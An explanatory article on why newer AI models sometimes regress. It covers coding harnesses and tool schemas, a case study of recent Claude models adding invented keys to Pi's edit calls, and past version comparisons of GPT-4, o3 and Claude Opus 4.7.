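# Regressions in newer AI models: general capability loss or optimisation for one environment

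## Models, harnesses and the possible causes of a regression

A newer AI model can solve more tasks than the model it replaces and still make an error that the older one did not. In the best-known recent case, Ronacher (2026) reported in *Better Models* that newer Claude models from Anthropic sometimes add invented fields to the edit calls of Pi, a third-party coding tool. Such a regression may mean that the model has lost some general ability, that training fitted it to one piece of software and left it worse at using others, or that the measurement is faulty. Distinguishing these causes requires knowing what surrounds a model while it works.

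### What a harness does

A language model only produces text. To fix a bug, it needs software that shows it the files, runs commands and saves the changes. This software is called a harness, or a "scaffold" in many papers. Some developers make a native harness for their own models, such as Anthropic's Claude Code for Claude and OpenAI's Codex for its GPT models. Other harnesses, such as Pi and OpenCode, work with models from several developers.

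*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that nearly all of these programs share. The harness first assembles a prompt, which in Codex contains general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note on what the model may do on the machine, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder and, last, the user's request. A server converts the prompt into tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, and the model generates new tokens one at a time. These form either a final answer or a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that requests a particular tool with particular arguments. The harness parses and checks the call, runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model writes an answer with no tool call. The model itself runs nothing, and according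 to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, it receives a tool's description and results but never its code.

The formal part of that description is the tool schema, which lists the arguments a tool accepts, their types and which of them it requires. Suppose an edit tool takes a file path and a list of replacements, each with an old text and a new one. A valid call, in the common data notation JSON, looks like this:

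```json
{
  "path": "src/config.py",
  "edits": [
    { "oldText": "timeout = 30", "newText": "timeout = 60" }
  ]
}
```

The next one is malformed:

```json
{
  "path": "src/config.py",
  "edits": [
    { "oldText": "timeout = 30", "newText": "timeout = 60",
      "requireUnique": true }
  ]
}
```

Any programmer can see what edit the second call is meant to make, but the schema has no field named `requireUnique`. A schema can forbid undeclared fields by setting `additionalProperties` to false, according to Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models*. A strict harness rejects the call and returns an error, after which the model usually tries again. A more lenient one may discard the extra field and make the edit. The same text from the same model can therefore produce an error in one harness and go unnoticed in another. The pass rate, the share of tasks solved, may be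 unaffected in both cases, since a model that gets the edit right on the second attempt can still finish the job.

Strict decoding prevents such calls by having the server block, as the model writes, every token that would break the schema. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* calls this grammar-constrained sampling. The technique guarantees that a call fits the schema but not that its contents are correct, so the model can still name the wrong file or replace the wrong line.

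Harnesses do not always turn on strict schema enforcement. The Codex function tools that Bolin reproduces all set `"strict": false`, so the model relies on its training and the instructions in its context to follow the schema.

### How the harness enters training

Those habits come largely from post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good examples. For a coding model, many of these are records of whole working sessions, including the tool definitions, calls and results, so each record contains the conventions of the harness that produced it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, also within a harness, and training makes the outputs that led to a reward more likely.

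The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes such a recipe in more detail than most developers provide. The team, part of the Chinese company Alibaba, fine-tuned its model partly on sessions that it had checked by running them. For software engineering, it then used reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for completing the task and penalised the tokens of any tool call that broke the format. A reward for completing the task might not discourage such calls on its own. According to *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), the harness usually stays fixed while the model changes, but it also shapes the sessions from which the model learns. The harness is therefore, in effect, part of the training environment.

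Outsiders know less about the large commercial models, though both leading American developers have confirmed the general point. Anthropic describes the schemas of its published tools as "trained-in" and states that Claude calls these tools more reliably than a custom tool that does the same thing. Gabriel Chua of OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2026) in *How I think about Codex*, wrote that Codex models are "trained in the presence of the harness". Both statements establish an advantage in the native harness but not a loss elsewhere, because a model can improve a great deal in its native harness and a little, or not at all, in others.

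### What counts as a regression

A regression is a drop in one measured behaviour from an older model, called the older sibling, to a newer model of the same family under the same test conditions. The score of model *M* in harness *H* on a fixed set of tasks is *s*(*M*, *H*), where higher is better. There is a regression in *H* if *s*(new, *H*) is lower than *s*(old, *H*) by more than scores vary between repeated runs of the same model.

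A low score is therefore not a regression in itself. The Qwen Team tested whether ten models could produce correctly formatted tool calls under prompts and schemas drawn from five coding harnesses, identified only by number. GPT-5.2 scored 84.0% with the first harness and 14.0% with the second. The comparison includes no earlier GPT model, so it does not show whether GPT-5.2 did better or worse than its predecessor.

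The same data do include two models from another family, GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7, made by the Chinese developer Z.ai. Under the second harness's format, GLM-4.7 scored 64.0% where GLM-4.6 had scored 86.0%, a regression of 22 points if the figures hold up. Under the fourth format, the score rose from 82.9% to 94.7%. Under the first, it rose less, from 85.8% to 91.0%. A smaller gain is not a regression, but people who say that a new model "has regressed" outside its native harness sometimes mean only that it improved less there.

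One number captures both situations. The version-by-harness interaction is the amount by which the change from older to newer model differs between two harnesses:

[*s*(new, *H*₁) − *s*(old, *H*₁)] − [*s*(new, *H*₂) − *s*(old, *H*₂)]

For GLM, the interaction is 11.8 − (−22.0), or 33.8 points, under the fourth and second formats. It is 6.6 points under the fourth and first, and GLM did not regress under either of those. A large interaction shows that the harness affects how the model changed, but the separate terms are needed to see whether any score fell.

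The results for the fifth format in that test are more suspect. GLM-4.6 scored 24.0% and GLM-4.7 scored 0.0%, while most of the other models scored between 77% and 94%. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that when a frontier model fails a task on every one of many trials, the task is usually broken. When a model handles one format perfectly and fails completely on another, the failure could well reflect a real tendency of the model, but it could also come from a quirk in how the test parses its output.

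A deliberate change of behaviour can look like a regression too. If a developer trains a model to ask before it deletes files, a test that counts immediate deletions will show a drop, and the proper response is to rewrite the test. Actual cases are often less clear. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes Claude Opus 4.7 as quite verbose relative to its predecessor and adds that the verbosity makes it smarter on hard problems. The model would then score worse on a test of brevity but better on a test of hard problems, and whether the lost brevity is a fault depends on what the user wanted.

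The phrase "same test conditions" is also ambiguous. Bolin notes that Codex has separate instructions for different models, so switching the model also changes part of the prompt. Anthropic also tunes Claude Code to each new model before release. A tester can keep the instructions fixed, but the newer model may then run on a prompt written for the older one. Giving each model its own instructions avoids this, but the test then compares two combinations of model and instructions. Both tests are reasonable, but a drop in performance points to the model alone only when the instructions are fixed.

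### Five causes and what each predicts

Capability loss means that the newer model can no longer do a task well in any environment. Its scores should therefore drop in every harness, including the native one, and on tests that use no harness. Training too heavily on one kind of task can cause such a loss. The Qwen Team says it limits its use of synthetic data to avoid over-specialisation and weaker adaptation to other tasks. Its Qwen3-Coder-Next scored higher than Qwen3-Next, the general model built on the same base, on the competitive-programming scale Codeforces (2,100 against 1,875), but lower on EvalPlus, a set of short coding exercises (86.6% against 89.0%). An unfamiliar coding harness cannot explain the lower score on short exercises, but a difference of 2.4 points without an error estimate is weak evidence of lost ability.

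Harness-specific adaptation means that training has fitted the model to one harness's conventions, so that it does worse, or gains less, under others. If this caused the regression, the results should show a version-by-harness interaction, in which the newer model holds steady or improves in the training harness but does worse than the older one elsewhere. Its errors should also lean towards the familiar conventions, for example using an argument name from the native tool. The natural way to test this is to compare the training harness with a held-out one, known to have played no part in training. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) makes this comparison on the same 500 tasks, with four harnesses used in training and a minimal fifth held out. Nobody outside the company knows which harnesses a commercial model was trained on, so third-party harnesses have to stand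 in for held-out ones. If the developer did train on one of them, the interaction may shrink or vanish even though adaptation took place.

In a deliberate trade-off, the developer knowingly accepts a loss, or the risk of one, in return for something else. A regression with this cause should come with a matching improvement in speed, cost or some other behaviour, and often with a public explanation. A trade-off made in the weights, the numbers that training sets inside a model, can look just like capability loss when the model is tested across harnesses. Only the improvement and the developer's account of its intentions distinguish the two. Developers can also make trade-offs in the harness. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium, after its own tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Users noticed the lower intelligence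 more than the shorter waits, and the company reversed the change a month later.

That episode overlaps with another cause, a change in the harness or in the serving system that runs the model for users, with the weights unchanged. If this is the cause, the trouble should start on the date of a software change, and the older model should get worse too if it runs on the same software. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. A later test showed that it caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company had shipped the instruction alongside Opus 4.7, so a user who upgraded that day and got worse results would naturally have blamed the new model. Harness changes can have much larger effects. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) ran one unchanged model on 169 tasks with little room for conversation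 history. The model completely solved 43 tasks, compared with 72 under a configuration that shortened old tool results and intervened when work stalled.

Faults in the serving system are harder to recognise because they affect every harness that calls the faulty servers, and so look like capability loss. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) traced weeks of complaints to three such faults. One sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers at first, and 16% in the worst hour. Another made the model occasionally produce Thai or Chinese characters in English answers. The character fault did not affect the same models on other companies' cloud platforms, which suggests running the model through a second provider as a check.

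A model's score can fall by chance even when neither the model nor the harness has changed. Anthropic notes that an agent's behaviour varies from run to run, and a model that succeeds three times in four will pass three trials in a row only about 42% of the time. On *n* tasks with a true pass rate *p*, the standard error of the measured rate is roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 7 percentage points for 50 tasks and an even chance of success. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard error of 10 points. Pairing the results task by task reduces this error, but not always enough to distinguish a real difference from chance. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three harnesses on 50 tasks in this way, and the largest gap was 8 points, with a 95% interval of 0 to 18 points. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that swapping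 the harness changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same one.

If a drop is due to chance, it should fade when someone repeats the test. Rare errors need particular care. If a model malforms one call in a hundred, a sample of 50 calls has about a 60% chance of containing no malformed calls, so the older model's clean record may be luck. Selection adds to the problem, because anyone who checks dozens of behaviours after each release will find a few that seem to have got worse, and those are the ones people write about.

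Several causes can operate together. Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that OpenAI's Codex team, investigating complaints of declining quality, found a combination of shifts in behaviour and smaller concrete problems, but no single large fault. At Anthropic in spring 2026, three changes reached different users on different dates, and their combined effect looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Combined causes are also harder to tell apart. A model with a slight capability loss and a strong adaptation to its native harness will do worse everywhere, and much worse in third-party tools, so a drop in the native harness does not rule adaptation out.

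## A case report: newer Claude models and Pi's edit tool

In early July 2026, Ronacher, a programmer who works on the tool, spent two days investigating the invented fields after seeing an entry in Pi's bug tracker. He found them in calls from Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. This surprised him. Small models often garble tool calls, but these models were large and recent, and the older Claude models did not make the error.

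### The fault and its conditions

Each entry in the `edits` list of Pi's tool should contain only an old text and a new text. The newer models wrote both texts and then added extra keys to the entry. Ronacher names sixteen invented keys. Some look like the options of a search-and-replace dialog (`unique`, `requireUnique`, `matchCase`, `forceMatchCount`). Others are common in structured data (`type`, `id`, `kind`, `notes`, `cost`, `children`). In one case the model added a second pair, `oldText2` and `newText2`, and left both empty. The oddest key, `event.0.additionalProperties`, resembles part of a schema or an error message.

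The edits in the invalid calls that Ronacher inspected were correct. Pi replaces text only where it matches the file exactly, so the model has to reproduce a passage character for character, and it had done so in these calls. Pi rejected them only because of the extra key, and each retry used a little of the user's time and some tokens.

Whether the error appeared depended heavily on the circumstances:

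| Condition | Invalid edit calls |
|---|---|
| A fresh session with a single request for an edit | none |
| Opus 4.8 continuing one particular user's session | about 20% |
| The same, with thinking blocks removed from the history | about half as many |
| With strict decoding turned on | none |
| Older Claude models | none |
| OpenAI's Codex models, all those available to Ronacher (GPT-5.6 was not) | none |

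Ronacher saw the error only with a history in which the model had read files, diagnosed a problem and then written an edit several lines long. Even then, he could reproduce it only with transcripts from another user, Petr Baudis. Many tests of tool calling use single requests, and a test suite of that kind would have missed the error in Opus 4.8.

The lower failure rate without thinking blocks is harder to interpret. A thinking block is the text in which a model reasons before it answers, and the harness can send earlier blocks back to the model with the rest of the history. Removing them shortens the history and also removes the model's reasoning about earlier edits, and either change could have lowered the failure rate. The drop could also be due to chance, since Ronacher doesn't give the number of trials. For true rates of 20% and 10%, each measured on *n* trials, the difference has a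 standard error of 0.5/√*n*. That is 10 percentage points with 25 trials per condition, as large as the difference, and 5 points with 100.

The clean record of the older models matters more, because without it this error would not be a regression. A model with a true failure rate of 20% would get through ten trials without an error 11% of the time, but through twenty only about 1% of the time. Twenty clean runs would therefore be good evidence that an older model does better than Opus 4.8 on this transcript, but not that it never makes the error, since ruling out even a 2% failure rate with 95% confidence takes about 150 clean runs. Ronacher does not list the older models he tried, so it is also unclear which release introduced the error.

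Replaying one model's session with another can also change the history that the second model receives. According to Pi's *Changelog*, versions before 1.3.0, which was released after the investigation, passed the previous model's thinking to the new model as plain text when the user switched models, so it appeared as part of the earlier replies. If Ronacher tested the other models by switching to them inside Baudis's session, they did not receive quite the same history as Opus 4.8. Removing the thinking seemed to halve the error rate, so this difference could explain part of the gap between the models. It probably does not explain all of it, because Opus 4.8 still failed about one time in ten with no thinking in its history.

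### The proposed cause

Ronacher's main hypothesis is that the error is a by-product of training, but he could observe only some of the steps in his argument.

Ronacher starts from a guess that the post-training of recent Claude models included Claude Code or a very similar harness. He infers this from the models' behaviour and from Claude Code's importance to Anthropic. Two statements by Anthropic make the guess plausible. The company describes its published tool schemas as "trained-in", and in October 2025 its documentation for its published edit tool, *Text editor tool*, told developers always to use the tool version that matched their model and warned that older versions might not work with newer models. Anthropic evidently fits models to particular edit tools. But Ronacher points out that the documented tool is not the one in Claude Code, so the documentation does not establish what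 the newer models were trained on.

Claude Code is closed-source, but its client runs on the user's machine, and Ronacher read the minified code, which is compressed and hard to follow but complete. Claude Code's edit tool has a flat schema, with `file_path`, `old_string`, `new_string` and an optional `replace_all` flag all at the top level. Pi's edit tool takes the same information in a nested form and under different names.

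The client also tolerates many errors in tool calls. It accepts several names for the same argument, including `old_str` for `old_string` and `path` for `file_path`. It converts values of the wrong type, repairs broken codes for special characters and silently discards keys that are not in the schema. If tool-call markup leaks into the text meant for the user, the client detects this, logs it and prompts the model to try again. The client does not use strict decoding. Ronacher presumes this is because Anthropic limits the complexity of tool definitions in strict mode and rejects requests that exceed the limit.

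The argument from here is again speculative. If reinforcement learning took place in a harness this forgiving, a call with a stray key would still have completed the task and earned the reward. Suppose that a fraction *p* of sessions include an edit call with a stray key, and that these sessions earn an average reward of *r*₁ while the rest earn *r*₀. The overall average is *p r*₁ + (1 − *p*) *r*₀, which changes with *p* at the rate *r*₁ − *r*₀. In a harness that discards the key, the two rewards are equal, so the reward does not favour a lower *p*. In a harness that rejects the call, *r*₁ is lower, but perhaps only by the penalty for one retry.

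Equal rewards do not raise *p* either, so they don't explain the habit. Ronacher suggests it came from the optional flag. In his account, Opus has learned that an edit may have one more field after the two texts. Pi's format has no such field, so the model has no trained name for it and makes up a plausible one each time. That would explain why the failures produced so many different keys instead of the same one.

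### How well the explanation fits

If the model were carrying over Claude Code's edit tool, the most natural stray key would be `replace_all`, or `replaceAll` in Pi's style of naming, but neither is among the sixteen invented keys. Four or five of the keys could plausibly be edit options, but `cost`, `children` and `notes` could not, and `oldText2` extends Pi's own naming. The list fits a general tendency to add extra fields better than it fits carryover from one particular tool. Ronacher's hypothesis includes both explanations, which predict different errors. A general tendency would put stray keys into calls to many tools, including calls made inside Claude Code, where the client discards them before anyone sees them. Strong carryover from Claude Code's edit tool would produce errors mainly on tools that resemble it.

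If Opus 4.8 adds stray keys everywhere and only strict harnesses report them, then the model has become worse in both Pi and Claude Code, but Claude Code hides the fault. Anyone who can record the model's raw output before Claude Code cleans it up could check this.

The forgiving client is ambiguous evidence for a similar reason. Ronacher treats it as a likely cause of the errors, but engineers usually write repair code because something keeps breaking. The repairs may have followed the models' mistakes, which would mean the models made such mistakes in Claude Code too. Anthropic also doesn't have to train its models in the client it ships. It could run the same tools under a stricter check, or penalise malformed calls directly, as the Qwen Team did with its coding model. Ronacher acknowledges that outsiders cannot know what happens in Anthropic's training environments.

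Ronacher's hypothesis also holds only if the amount of training in Claude Code, or its influence, grew a good deal between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8. He suggests that Anthropic trained its older models before a harness like Claude Code was the obvious target. But Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 and Opus 4.5 that November, and he recalls that Opus 4.5 adapted exceptionally well to unfamiliar edit tools when it came out. Such growth may well have happened, but no public evidence establishes it.

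Pi's edit tool was also changing over the same period. Pi's *Changelog* lists a release at the end of March 2026 that made the `edits` list the only way to describe a replacement. Until then, the tool had mixed a form for single edits with a form for several, and according to the release notes, this caused repeated invalid calls and retries. Anthropic had not yet released Opus 4.7 or 4.8, so some models were getting the tool wrong before the newer Claude models appeared, though the notes do not identify them and the mistake was a different one. Good memories of Opus 4.5 at its launch also come from an edit tool with a different schema, so they cannot replace a test of Opus 4.5 on the current tool.

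The Codex models that Ronacher tested handled Pi's tool without this error, even though OpenAI trained them around its own harness, whose edit tool is further from Pi's than Claude Code's is. Willison notes that Claude's tool searches for a text and replaces it, whereas Codex uses a patch format called `apply_patch`. Adaptation to a native harness therefore cannot be the whole explanation unless the two companies' training differs in some relevant way, possibly in its tolerance of mistakes.

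The difference could also lie in how each company encodes a tool call. According to Ronacher, gpt-oss, a pair of models that OpenAI has released openly, writes a marker before JSON, which the server can use to start blocking invalid tokens. Anthropic does not document its format, but Ronacher believes, based on leaked fragments, that Claude writes a simple argument such as a file path directly and has to write a list of objects as JSON inside the argument. For Pi, that means putting several lines of code into a JSON string, with special characters for every line break and quotation mark, and then closing the string, the entry and the list in the right order. Claude Code's flat tool would not require this.

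The invented keys appear at the hardest point in the task. After several hundred tokens of escaped code, the model closes the string and must write either a brace, which ends the entry, or a comma, which commits it to naming another key. Ronacher suspects that Anthropic's servers enforce basic JSON syntax even when strict decoding is off, and that this contributes to the error because a model that has made a small mistake can't undo it and has to complete a valid but pointless field.

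An explanation based on encoding requires no assumption about Claude Code. It accounts for the position of the error, its absence from very simple requests and, in part, the variety of the keys. It does not explain why older Claude models could do the same task, unless Anthropic changed the encoding or the sampling between versions. Such a change would affect both Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, as would a change in training. Both explanations could also be true, if training made the models worse at using a format that was always difficult.

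The remaining possible causes look less likely. A deliberate trade-off would need a benefit, and an empty `oldText2` has none. A change in Pi alone would not have affected only the newest Claude models. Strict decoding removed the error, but it would have done so whatever the cause, so its success doesn't favour any explanation.

### Malformed calls inside Claude Code

Users of Claude Code also reported bad tool calls from Opus 4.8. If a model fails in its own developer's harness, a poor fit with other developers' harnesses explains at most part of the problem.

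One detailed complaint came from a Windows user who had connected several outside tools, including Telegram, through MCP, a standard for adding tools to a harness. Opus 4.8 produced tool calls with unfinished strings, missing braces and cut-off arguments. Claude Code could not parse them and rejected the whole turn, including any text for the user, so the assistant seemed to have gone silent. The errors began within about five to ten turns, intermittently at first and then almost every time. Retrying did not help, and the conversation was blocked for roughly half an hour. Switching to Opus 4.7 with the same instructions, tools and conversation history fixed the problem at once.

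The news aggregator PulseAugur summarises a related complaint in *Claude Opus 4.8 bug corrupts tool calls in Japanese environments*. According to the summary, arguments appeared as raw text and the markup around calls turned into meaningless tokens, mostly in long sessions. The model then imitated its own corrupted output, which made the problem worse. Opus 4.7 was unaffected. This is a second-hand account of a user's report, so its claims still need to be verified.

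Neither complaint seems to describe the fault in Pi, where the calls are valid JSON but contain invented keys that break Pi's schema. The calls in Claude Code were either invalid JSON or not recognisable as calls. Nobody could have noticed Pi's fault in Claude Code, because the client discards unknown keys. One underlying weakness might still produce both, perhaps because the model loses its place in nested text and the server's checks turn some of the resulting errors into stray keys. But if those checks enforce JSON syntax, as Ronacher suspects, it is hard to see how unfinished strings got past them, except where something cut the output short.

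A model that uses many of its output tokens on thinking can reach its limit partway through a tool call, which would fit the missing braces and truncated arguments. Opus 4.7 would have avoided this problem if it thought more briefly. The limit cannot explain the invented keys, which come at the end of complete and otherwise correct entries. Long context is a weaker explanation for the Telegram case, because the user was running a version of Opus 4.8 with a million-token context window, and ten turns plus a few kilobytes of instructions would have filled very little of it.

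A bug in the client is also possible. The user kept the same client when changing models, so the bug can't be one that affects all models equally. But it could affect only Opus 4.8, because a harness can treat each model differently.

Imitation best fits a fault that starts as an occasional slip and becomes nearly constant. Language models continue patterns, so broken calls in the history make further ones more likely. PulseAugur lists three remedies: going back to Opus 4.7, splitting work into shorter sessions, and replacing the history with a summary. The last two remove the bad examples but also shorten the context, so their success would not show whether imitation or context length was the cause. Deleting only the failed calls would show which it was.

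Imitation cannot explain the first bad call, and Opus 4.7 recovered with what the user described as the same history. At most, imitation amplifies a difference between the two models, which could be in how often they make errors or in how readily they copy them. It may also have contributed in Pi, where a rejected call normally stays in the conversation with its error message. If Baudis's session already contained failures, some of the 20% could be due to copying. Repeated runs from that session produced many different keys, so the model was not simply copying names, but it could have been copying the general pattern of adding a key.

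The reports from Claude Code make it less likely that the fault is confined to third-party harnesses, but they do not rule that out. Claude Code is Anthropic's own harness, but the failing calls in the Telegram case went to MCP tools, whose schemas came from outside Anthropic.

### What changed afterwards

Pi moved towards strict decoding over the following months, and version 0.84.2 added it as an experimental option for the edit tool and three other built-in tools. The same release began accepting malformed calls in which the model supplied a single edit where the schema required a list. Pi had previously rejected these calls and now treats the edit as a list with one entry. Ronacher had found this kind of tolerance in Claude Code, which had been less strict than Pi.

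Version 0.86.0 turned strict decoding on by default for the built-in tools, in a mode that Pi calls "strict-prefer". The notes give no reason for the change, but it matches Ronacher's conclusion in July. He wrote that he had long been wary of strict decoding because it can lower the quality of a model's output, but that this bug had shifted his view considerably.

The new default also makes it harder to tell whether a model tends to invent keys. Pi added support for Claude Opus 5.5 a little later, in version 0.87.1, so people who use that model with Pi's standard settings will see few or no invented keys in their edits either way. To find out, a tester has to turn the constraint off, using an extension that redefines the tool with `constrainedSampling` set to false.

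Ronacher deliberately left Claude Fable out of his July tests. Anthropic's safeguards pass some requests for Fable to a weaker Opus model, and he was not sure he would be told when this happened, so a bad call might have come from Opus. Version 0.86.0 of Pi added a setting that can disable such substitutions, which removes most of that difficulty. One developer whose own tool runs on Pi's software reported that Fable had the same problem and failed about one edit in five or six. That estimate was an impression from daily use, not a count, but it is close to the rate Ronacher measured for Opus 4.8.

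The case led Willison to ask whether harnesses like Pi should include several edit tools and give each model the one that suits it best. Ronacher leaned towards this when he wrote that fighting a model's trained habits is probably futile for anyone who wants its best performance. Separate tools would reduce errors but make models harder to compare, because a new model and its predecessor might use different tools.

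Two months later, Ronacher's *Astra for Coding* (2026) described a different problem with an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, which he had left to work on a programming project unsupervised for 35 hours. In the Codex harness, several of the subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the job) edited files by running short Python scripts that searched for and replaced strings, and never used the patch tool. The scripts were hard for a person to follow, and Ronacher was not used to such behaviour from earlier OpenAI models. In Pi he mostly saw Astra use the ordinary edit tool, and he reports no malformed calls.

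A model that had simply adapted to its native harness would do the reverse, using Codex's own tool faithfully and avoiding Pi's. The comparison is loose, because the subagents in Codex were working unattended on a huge task, while much of his experience with Pi came from ordinary programming. But it does show that a count of malformed calls can miss a change in how a model uses its tools, since a model that stops calling the edit tool no longer makes malformed calls to it.

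### From one transcript to a rate

The 20% figure measures how often Opus 4.8 failed when it continued a session from one user, Baudis, whose transcripts Ronacher used because his own did not show the error. Running that session a thousand times would give a precise rate for it but no information about other sessions. The rate across all of Pi's users is the average over their sessions, including the many that never fail. If one session in a hundred behaved like Baudis's and the rest were clean, about 0.2% of edits would go wrong, which would be little more than a curiosity. If one in four did, the figure would be 5%, enough to be a daily nuisance. The July evidence is compatible with both rates.

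Showing that the fault exists takes much less evidence. One transcript is enough if the new model repeatedly makes invalid calls when given it and the old model makes none. The contrast with fresh sessions is enough to show that context matters. Others can repeat the test as long as Anthropic keeps both models available.

Replaying sessions can show which formats and histories trigger the error, but tests like these can't directly show what caused it, because they all use finished models. Between Opus 4.8 and its predecessors, Anthropic changed the training data, the rewards, perhaps the encoding of tool calls, and much else at the same time. Showing directly that a forgiving harness produced the error would require training the same model twice, once with a forgiving harness and once with a strict one.

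## Comparisons of older and newer versions

Unlike Ronacher's case, which started from an error in one tool, most claims that a model has got worse start when someone runs the same tests on an older and a newer version and the newer one scores lower. This can establish a regression, but new versions tend to come with new default settings, new instructions and an updated harness, any of which can lower a score.

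### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

An early dispute over GPT-4 shows that results can depend heavily on how a test scores a model's answers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same prompts. One test used 50 easy problems from the programming site LeetCode. The prompt asked for code only, and the researchers submitted the replies unedited to the site's automatic judge, which accepted 52% of the March version's replies and 10% of the June version's. Another test told the model to think step by step and asked whether a given number was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the June version.

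Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, disagreed with the many readers who took the paper as proof that GPT-4 had declined. They argued that only the model's behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt) had changed, not its capability (what it can do). They were responding to the first version of the paper, in which all 500 numbers were prime and the code had to run exactly as written. The revised version, which contains the figures above, adds 500 composite numbers and a second way of scoring the code.

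The June version had started to put markdown fences around its code, the rows of backticks that make a chat window display text as a program. The judge treated the fences as part of the program and rejected it. When Chen and colleagues stripped away everything but the code, the drop disappeared, both for GPT-4 and for the cheaper GPT-3.5:

| Replies that passed LeetCode's tests | March 2023 | June 2023 |
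|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, as written | 52% | 10% |
| GPT-4, code only | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, as written | 22% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5, code only | 46% | 48% |

GPT-4's fall of 42 points is about five standard errors, so chance can't explain it. This is a real regression in following an instruction, and it would have broken any software that passed GPT-4's replies straight to a Python interpreter. But the June version hadn't become worse at programming. The rise from 52% to 70% is just under two standard errors, so the evidence that its code improved is weaker than the evidence that its format changed. Pi's rejected edits are similar, because their content is correct but in a form the software can't accept.

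A strict parser can also lower the older model's score. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on questions that required several Wikipedia searches, using an agent built with LangChain, a framework for connecting language models to other software. GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In one example, the March version found the right answer but didn't use the format LangChain required, so the agent returned a parsing error. Some of the apparent gain in research ability was therefore an improvement in formatting.

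Narayanan and Kapoor ran their own test on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". On a test made up only of primes, the March version would therefore appear nearly perfect and the June version would have very low accuracy. The revised paper confirms the pattern for the June version, which recognised 2.4% of the primes and 99.8% of the composites, for an average close to chance.

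The revised figures for March fit less well. A model that always answered "prime" would score 50% on the balanced set. GPT-4 scored 84.0%, so it must have recognised at least 68% of the composites even if it got every prime right. The two groups probably disagree because they chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used only numbers with no factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and about 95% of the composites in their range have a factor below 30. The March version could apparently find an easy factor and otherwise guessed "prime". This is a poor way to test for primes, but Narayanan and Kapoor went too far in calling all the models "equally awful".

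The June version had largely stopped writing out its steps. Its average reply to the prime questions shrank from 638 characters to 4. The effect is clearer in another of the paper's tests, in which GPT-4 had to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits leads to 1.) GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% when the prompt told it to think step by step, but rose from 27.0% to 32.0% without that instruction. The drop therefore came from how the newer version responded to the instruction, and probably not from weaker arithmetic. A prompt that got the June version to write out its steps would have shown whether it could still do the arithmetic.

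Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a model gets its capabilities from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage that developers don't repeat for an update, while fine-tuning mostly changes which capabilities it displays. That assumption was reasonable for two versions of GPT-4 three months apart, but it is a poor one now because reasoning models owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning after pre-training. Further training of that kind could damage an ability as well as hide it.

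### Regressions that developers reported

Developers sometimes report a regression in the system card they publish with a new model. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) compares the reasoning model o3 with its predecessor o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. o3 answered 59% of the questions correctly, up from 47% for o1, but it also hallucinated (made things up) more often, at a rate of 33% compared with 16%.

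OpenAI's explanation is that o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more true ones and more false ones. The figures agree with this if the rates of right and wrong answers are both shares of all the questions. In that case, o1 left 37% of the questions unanswered and o3 only 8%, so o3 gave 29 more answers per hundred questions, a net gain of 12 right ones and 17 wrong ones. It seems that o3 had more knowledge than o1 but was less likely to leave a question unanswered when it lacked the knowledge. The smaller o4-mini is an example of a model with less knowledge than o1. Its rate of right answers (36%) was lower than o1's, and its rate of wrong answers (48%) was higher.

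This explanation does not show why training made o3 so much more likely to answer, and OpenAI wrote that the cause needed more research. A useful test would be to have both models answer equally often, for instance by telling o1 to guess, and then count the errors again. If o1 then made as many errors as o3, the regression would be due entirely to o3's greater tendency to answer.

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, had larger drops alongside its gains. Anthropic's launch announcement describes it as a better financial analyst than Opus 4.6 and better at using notes that it keeps in files. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, a long review of the model, also judged it a substantial improvement overall. Anthropic's system card nevertheless records several lower scores:

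| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 80.8% | 87.6% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 72.7% | 77.9% |
| Finding obscure facts on the web (BrowseComp) | 83.7% | 79.3% |
| Multi-step research (DeepSearchQA) | 91.3% | 89.1% |
| Retrieval from 256,000 tokens (MRCR v2) | 91.9% | 59.2% |
| Retrieval from 1 million tokens (MRCR v2) | 78.3% | 32.2% |

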